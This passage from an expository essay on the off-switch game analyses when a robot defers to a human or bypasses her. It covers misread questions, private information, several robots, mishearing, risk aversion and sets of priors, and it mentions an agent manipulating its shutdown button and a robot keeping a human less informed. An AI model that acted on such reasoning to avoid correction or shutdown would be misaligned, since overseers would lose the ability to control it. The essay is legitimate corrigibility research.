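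Rob, too, has to consider how customers will read the question. Suppose half of his customers are heavy sleepers, to whom a hotel with building work is still worth 5. If everyone takes the question as a warning, the light sleepers refuse, the heavy sleepers approve, and asking is worth 2.5 on average. If everyone takes it as routine, they all approve, and asking is worth −7.5 on average. Rob should therefore ask about a hotel with building work only if he thinks the customer is at least 75% likely to take the question as a warning. Otherwise he should leave the hotel unbooked without asking. Whether he defers therefore depends on what he thinks the customer believes about his prior.

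### A formula for any prior

Wängberg and colleagues give a general formula that can include the probability that a customer misreads the question, and it doesn't require the prior to have a particular shape. They apply Harsanyi's lottery twice. The first lottery determines the action's utility, and the second determines whether the human is rational and picks the better option or "anti-rational" and picks the worse one. The probability that the human is rational can depend on whether the action is good or bad.

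The robot then needs only five numbers. Let p be the probability that the action is good, G its average utility when it is good, and B the average size of the loss when it is bad. Let r be the probability that the human answers correctly if the action is good, and s the same probability if it is bad. Then

- acting is worth pG − (1 − p)B,
- asking is worth prG − (1 − p)(1 − s)B,
- switching off is worth 0.

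Asking is better than acting if (1 − p)sB is greater than p(1 − r)G. In words, the losses that she would correctly prevent must outweigh the gains that she would mistakenly refuse. (The formulas printed in the paper contain misprints, and these are the versions that follow from its proof.)

For a hotel with building work, p is 0.5, G is 5, B is 20 and r is 1. A light sleeper who takes the question as routine gives the wrong answer about a bad hotel, so s is the probability that customers take the question as a warning. The formula gives 2.5 − 10(1 − s) for asking, which is positive when s is above 0.75, as before. A rational customer who misunderstands Rob's prior is, to him, no different from one who makes mistakes.

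The formula that uses these five numbers is exact only if Alice's chance of a mistake is the same for all good actions and the same for all bad ones, though the two chances can differ. Wängberg and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the five numbers are enough for any beliefs and any kind of irrationality. The noisy Alice of the first section (β = 10) doesn't meet this condition, because she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. Under the prior from −40 to 60, she is right about 88% of the good bookings and 83% of the bad ones. The formula puts the value of asking her at about 14.6 instead of the correct 16.5 or so, and a robot that used it would trust her less than it should.

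Benavoli and colleagues object that the irrational human in this model minimises her own utility. This objection has little force when she has only two options, because if she doesn't pick the better one, she picks the worse. Calling her anti-rational is then only a convenient way to record how often she makes mistakes. With ten hotels to choose from, the model would be far too pessimistic, since someone who misses the best hotel rarely ends up with the worst.

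### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the example with Alice and Beth, people got the worst results when they were wrong about Rob. But private information can lead a robot to avoid the off switch even when the human is rational, both players know the prior, and the prior is correct. Garber and colleagues show this in a version of the off-switch game where the human and the robot each see only part of the situation.

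In their main example, an assistant has code meant to delete files from a woman's computer. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following utilities.

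| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, higher than under any other plan. The human gives the same answers when asked under both plans, but under the second she cannot refuse legacy code that would have worked.

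If the two types of code are equally likely, the assistant's best plan never includes asking about legacy code, whatever probability strictly between 0 and 1 it gives to the human having version 1.0 of the operating system. It should discard legacy code without asking if that probability is below 25% and run it without asking if it is above 25%. If the assistant always asked, her answers about legacy code would be wrong on both systems, because she would refuse it on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it fails. In the basic off-switch game, uncertainty about the human's utility was enough to make a robot defer to a rational human. Here it is not enough, because she lacks a fact she needs to answer well.

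Giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant by Garber and colleagues, the human's system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask about both types of code. She approves only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant does best to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which raises the average to 4/3.

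To see why, suppose she sees the whole number and the assistant still asks about both types. On version 1.1 she would approve, because running the code there is worth 0.5 on average. Asking about type A would therefore no longer protect her from losing 2 on that version. It would only lead her to refuse type A on version 1.0, where running it would have been worth 1. The average would be 7/6, which is better than before she had the extra information but worse than if the assistant ran type A on its own.

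The extreme cases are more intuitive. If the human already knows everything useful that the robot has seen, they lose nothing by having the robot always ask, even when neither knows the whole situation. If the robot knows everything useful that the human has seen, it never needs to ask. A robot that can tell the human everything it has seen can create the first case, so it can always defer. In the hotel example, Rob would only have to mention the building work, and then nobody would need to know his prior. A partial report is less reliable. Garber and colleagues found games in which letting the assistant send more messages, but still too few for a full report, makes it defer less.

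They also studied a human who, like Beth, infers nothing from the robot's choice to ask. They consider this a more realistic model of a person with limited time and attention. The surprising results above also hold for her. More information can now leave her worse off, because she may use it without considering why the robot asked. A robot that shares her goal can therefore have a reason to keep her less informed.

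In these examples, the robot avoids the off switch only when doing so raises the human's expected utility. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem, because the utilities in the model may not capture everything she cares about. They leave open how often such cases occur in practice and what happens when the human and robot have different priors. Still, the examples suggest that a designer who wants deference should first look at what the human can see, because a carefully chosen prior will not help much if she has to decide without the relevant facts.

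### Several robots

When several robots work together, each also has to consider what the others believe. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, give two robots a choice between two actions and a third option, which is to let a human choose for them. The robots are uncertain which of two games they are playing. They call the system corrigible if it has only one Nash equilibrium and both robots ask in it. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice.)

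Two robots can interfere with each other even if both want what the human wants, because they may have different priors about what that is. Dable-Heath and colleagues avoid this problem in their worked cases by giving the robots the same beliefs about the game and the human's reliability. Because they think people are unlikely to understand how an AI system models the world, they also assume that the human answers by a fixed rule and so would never take a question as a warning.

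The results depend on how much the robots affect each other. If each robot has a best action regardless of what the other does, but neither is sure which action that is, both are more willing to ask a more reliable human, as in the ordinary off-switch game. If the game is more like rock-paper-scissors, where each robot's best action depends on the other's choice, a robot with certain beliefs becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less reliable. A designer who tested each robot alone could easily miss this.

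In a second model, a robot defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask a human who knows the game and has seen the attacker's move. A theorem gives two conditions for the robot to ask, and both amount to comparing the human's odds of being right with the robot's own confidence. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that isolating a server is 6 units of utility better than leaving it running, and a 20% chance that it is 10 units worse. Weighted by probability, the advantage of isolating the server is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and the advantage of leaving it running is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The robot should ask if the human's odds of being right are better than 4.8 to 2, which means she is right more than about 71% of the time.

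If the human is always right, the defender asks whenever it has any real doubt about which action is better. If the human chooses at random, asking is never better than acting alone. The prior and the human's reliability therefore play much the same roles as in the game with one robot.

The defender's expected advantages also depend on what it thinks the attacker will do, and Dable-Heath and colleagues calculate this by assuming that the attacker doesn't know about the human. An attacker that did know might behave differently, and the defender would need new beliefs before it could decide whether to ask the human. Dable-Heath and colleagues also expect defenders to ask less often as the number of attackers and possible actions grows, because each answer then gives the defender less information. They give all their robots fixed beliefs and leave open whether robots that learn could "learn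 their way" out of the conditions that make them defer.

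## Robots that may mishear the human or hold several priors at once

Neth gives two reasons why a robot might not defer, even when there is only one robot, no attacker, and a human who knows exactly what she wants. The robot might not want to learn what she thinks, or it might be unsure that what it hears reflects what she wants. Both objections concern the analogy Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew between deferring and Good's theorem on free information. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems follow decision rules, although nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to one.

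### Good's theorem

Good's theorem, which has a short proof, is that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone about to choose. It raises expected utility unless the same act would be best whatever the person learned. The hotel example with the prior from −40 to 60 shows why.

| | Alice would say yes (60%) | Alice would say no (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 30 | −20 | 10 |
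| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without her answer, Rob has to pick a row, and the best average is 10. With her answer, he can pick the better entry in each column, 30 and 0, for an average of 18. The best entry in each column is at least as high as the entry in the row he would otherwise pick, so choosing column by column can't do worse on average. Frank Ramsey reached this result before Good, in an unpublished note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

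The proof needs three assumptions:

- Rob maximises expected utility, and is certain that he will still do so after learning.
- He is certain that he will update his beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- The information is free, which means that it changes his beliefs but not his options or how much he values each outcome.

Information can fail the last condition even if it costs no money. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of being told who the murderer is before you read a detective novel. Neth points out that if Rob asks Alice, this might change her preferences, and that Rob might then have a reason to steer her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

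The theorem also assumes that Rob can choose freely after he hears the human's answer, whereas deferring binds him to follow it. This difference does not matter if her answers are always right.

### When Rob may mishear

Neth's main example uses the more confident Rob, whose prior is uniform from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if he always hears Alice correctly. Now suppose that he takes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, with probability e. Good hotels are worth 45 on average and bad ones −5, so asking is worth

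0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e.

Rob therefore books without asking if e is above about 1.2%. At 2%, asking is worth about 39.7.

A bad phone line could cause such errors, as could a human who lies, deceives herself or answers strategically. The noisy human in the bell-curve model rarely makes a mistake when much is at stake, whereas Neth assumes the same error rate for every hotel.

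How much error Rob can tolerate depends on his prior. If his prior is uniform from −a to b, with b at least as large as a, he asks as long as the error rate e is below a²/(a² + b²).

| Range of the prior | Value of booking | Value of asking if he hears correctly | Error rate at which he stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to 90 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 0.3% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −20 to 90 | 35 | 36.8 | 4.7% |
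| −40 to 90 | 25 | 31.2 | 16.5% |
| −90 to 90 | 0 | 22.5 | 50% |

Extending the range of Rob's prior downwards gives him more reason to ask, because a refusal becomes more believable and a mistaken booking becomes worse. But Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, a robot with a confident enough prior will act without asking. Even if Rob mishears only one answer in 1,000, he books without asking when his prior runs from −2 to 90.

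Asking again is a simpler remedy for some errors. Suppose Rob mishears 2% of the time, but asks again whenever he hears a no and cancels only if he hears it twice. If the two errors are independent, he wrongly cancels 0.04% of good hotels. Asking is then worth about 40.46, so he asks. Repeating the question won't help if Alice is deceiving herself, because she will give the same wrong answer both times.

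Neth is more worried about an example from Russell's book, in which a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. If Rob is confident in the plan but not quite sure he would hear people correctly, he might carry it out without asking. Whether he does depends on how bad he thinks the result could be, as in the example with a 1% chance of disaster.

A better prior can therefore meet this objection, but Neth sees the need for one as a problem. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, since the robot would defer anyway. If answers can mislead, designers have to get the prior right instead, which Neth presumes is just as hard. That seems slightly too pessimistic. Rob's prior only has to reach far enough below zero for him to ask, so he still asks if a designer puts the lower end at −40 when it should be −30. But a prior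 that leaves out orange skies altogether fails, and designers are likely to miss things like that.

### Cautious robots that avoid information

Neth's other objection applies to robots that don't value information the way Good assumed. Some of these robots are natural choices for high-stakes work because they pay special attention to the worst possible outcome.

If a human's answers are always right, none of these robots has a reason to bypass her, because asking her never leaves the robot worse off than acting alone or doing nothing. A robot may have a reason to bypass her when her answer leaves some doubt.

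The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is one alternative to expected utility. A risk-averse agent of this kind starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. Suppose Rob squares the probabilities, and the hotel has a 90% chance of being worth 45 and a 10% chance of being worth −5. He values booking at −5 + 0.9² × 50 = 35.5.

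If Rob mishears 2% of the time, a no lowers the chance that the hotel is good to about 16%. A Rob who maximised expected utility would still book, because the hotel would be worth about 2.8 on average, so hearing the answer would do no harm. The risk-averse Rob would cancel. Before he asks, he can work out that booking only after a yes gives him a 99.8% chance of avoiding the worst outcome and an 88.2% chance of a good hotel. He values that at −5 + 0.998² × 5 + 0.882² × 45, or about 35.0. Booking without asking is worth 35.5 to him, so he would rather book before she can answer.

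But when Alice's answer is binding, risk aversion makes Rob slightly more willing to ask, because her veto makes the worst outcome rarer. The risk-averse Rob asks as long as he mishears less than about 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the Rob who maximises expected utility.

Risk-weighted theories violate independence, the condition that if you prefer A to B, you should still prefer A when both come with the same chance of getting C instead. Bradley and Steele describe someone whose preference reverses. Before learning whether C will happen, this person wants to end up with B, but after learning that it won't, they would choose A, so they will pay to avoid finding out.

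### A set of priors

A designer who lacks the information to choose exact probabilities could give the robot a set of priors instead of one. Bradley and Steele show how this can make free information unwelcome. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. You can bet that the marble is black, gaining 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong.

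Every prior in your set gives black a probability of 50%, so the bet is worth 1. Suppose someone offers to tell you which urn the coin toss selected. Whether it was X or Y, the probability of black could then be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. If you judge each option by its lowest expected utility across the set, you would refuse the bet in either case and get 0. Knowing this in advance, you would pay any amount up to 1 not to be told.

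Good's theorem still applies to each prior separately. For example, someone certain that all the black marbles are in X would want to know which urn it was, and would bet only if it was X. Bradley and Steele compare the set of priors to a committee. Each member would welcome the information if they could decide alone afterwards. But they all know the committee will refuse the bet once informed, so they agree it is better not to know.

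The same problem arises if Rob doesn't know how far to trust Alice. Suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, so booking is worth 1, and her answer is right with probability r. Asking is then worth

0.5 × r × 3 − 0.5 × (1 − r) × 1 = 2r − 0.5.

If Rob's set allows any r from 0.6 to 1, the lowest value of asking is 0.7, so he books without asking. A less cautious Rob, with a single prior for r that is uniform over the same range, would expect her to be right 80% of the time, value asking at 1.1, and ask.

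Caution about Alice's tastes has the opposite effect. Suppose Rob knows that she is right 90% of the time, but his priors for the chance that the hotel is good range from 20% to 80%. The lowest expected utility across these priors is −0.2 for booking and 0.46 for asking, so he asks. With a single prior of 80%, he would have booked. A designer who uses a set of priors to encourage deference should therefore let the priors vary about what people want, but keep the range for how reliable people are as narrow as the evidence allows.

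The designer could also change the decision rule. Bradley and Steele favour a more permissive one, which rules out an option only if every prior agrees that another is better. They proved that this rule never requires anyone to refuse free information, but it sometimes permits refusing it, or even paying to avoid it. They argue that no plausible rule for sets of priors can do better. Because the rule sometimes lets Rob decline to ask, he would need a further instruction, such as to ask whenever his priors disagree. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent similarly needs a separate rule to hand control to its mentor.

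### A robot that doubts its own reasoning

Neth showed in *Rational Aversion to Information* (2023) that even a robot that has a single prior and maximises expected utility may avoid information if it isn't certain it will update correctly. In one example, Ann can bet on the second flip of a coin whose bias she doesn't know, and can look at the first flip before deciding. If she sees heads, she should raise her probability of heads on the second flip to 2/3. A bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails then has an expected value of $1/3.

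But Ann thinks there is a probability ε that she will overreact. If she does, she will become far too sure of heads and choose a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which is worth −2 by the correct probabilities. Looking at the first flip is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε. Without looking, she can do no better than 0, so she should refuse to look if ε is above 1/7, even if she would not in fact have overreacted.

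Neth proved that an agent with any doubt of this kind, however small, would rather not receive free information in some possible decision. The proof assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act is best. There are good reasons to expect an advanced AI system to have such doubts. Exact updating by Bayes' rule takes too much computation in large problems, and a system with an accurate model of its own hardware and software will assign some probability to their failing.

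This gives Rob no reason to avoid a binding off switch, since what he would conclude from Alice's answer doesn't matter if he has to obey it. But it could give him a reason to avoid conversations that leave him free to choose, which are how he is supposed to learn her preferences. Neth acknowledges that the objections depend on whether her answer is binding. Rob might not ask for a binding answer because he could mishear it, and he might prefer not to hear a non-binding one, or hear it and then ignore it.

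A prior over human utilities can make asking more valuable to Rob, so that he accepts a larger risk of making a mistake with the answer, but it can't remove his doubts about his own reasoning.

### Replies to Neth

Benavoli and colleagues answered these objections in December 2025. On sets of priors, they distinguish how a robot learns from what it learns about. Their robot uses a single prior to learn several utilities, so a designer doesn't need a set of priors to respect someone who can't rank two options. This approach doesn't help a designer who lacks the evidence to choose a single prior, which was one of Neth's reasons for considering sets.

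Their answer on independence is similar. They agree that it is too strong a condition for human preferences, and would have Rob learn from the data whether a particular person satisfies it. Rob could then respect Alice's aversion to risk while still maximising expected utility over his own uncertainty about her, so he would still have a reason to listen to her. That seems a good answer for risks that Alice would judge for herself, but it is less helpful if people also want Rob to be cautious about misunderstanding them.

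One objection is that exact updating is intractable. The reply is that simulated robots still deferred when they updated only approximately. But those robots treated their approximate posteriors as correct and could not refuse the human's message. The simulations therefore show that a robot can defer despite imperfect updating, but they don't test what happens when a robot doubts its own updating.

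On misleading answers, Benavoli and colleagues point out that their model assumes from the start that the human makes mistakes. In saying so they concede Neth's main point, since they also found that an uncertain robot defers to such a human only when Δ is not negative. They add that people have no incentive to lie to a robot that shares their goals, though they expect deception could arise with several people and several AI systems. But people can deceive themselves without an incentive, so this argument doesn't rule out self-deception.

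Benavoli and colleagues accept that one objection remains open, which is that an AI system might not update by Bayes' rule, or might decide not to update at all when people tell it their preferences. Nobody knows how a system should revise its beliefs when possibilities turn up that its model never included, and a prior can't assign probabilities to possibilities that its designer hasn't described. They also left time out of their model. They cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's observation that an agent that plans ahead may accept a loss now so that it can manipulate its shutdown button later.
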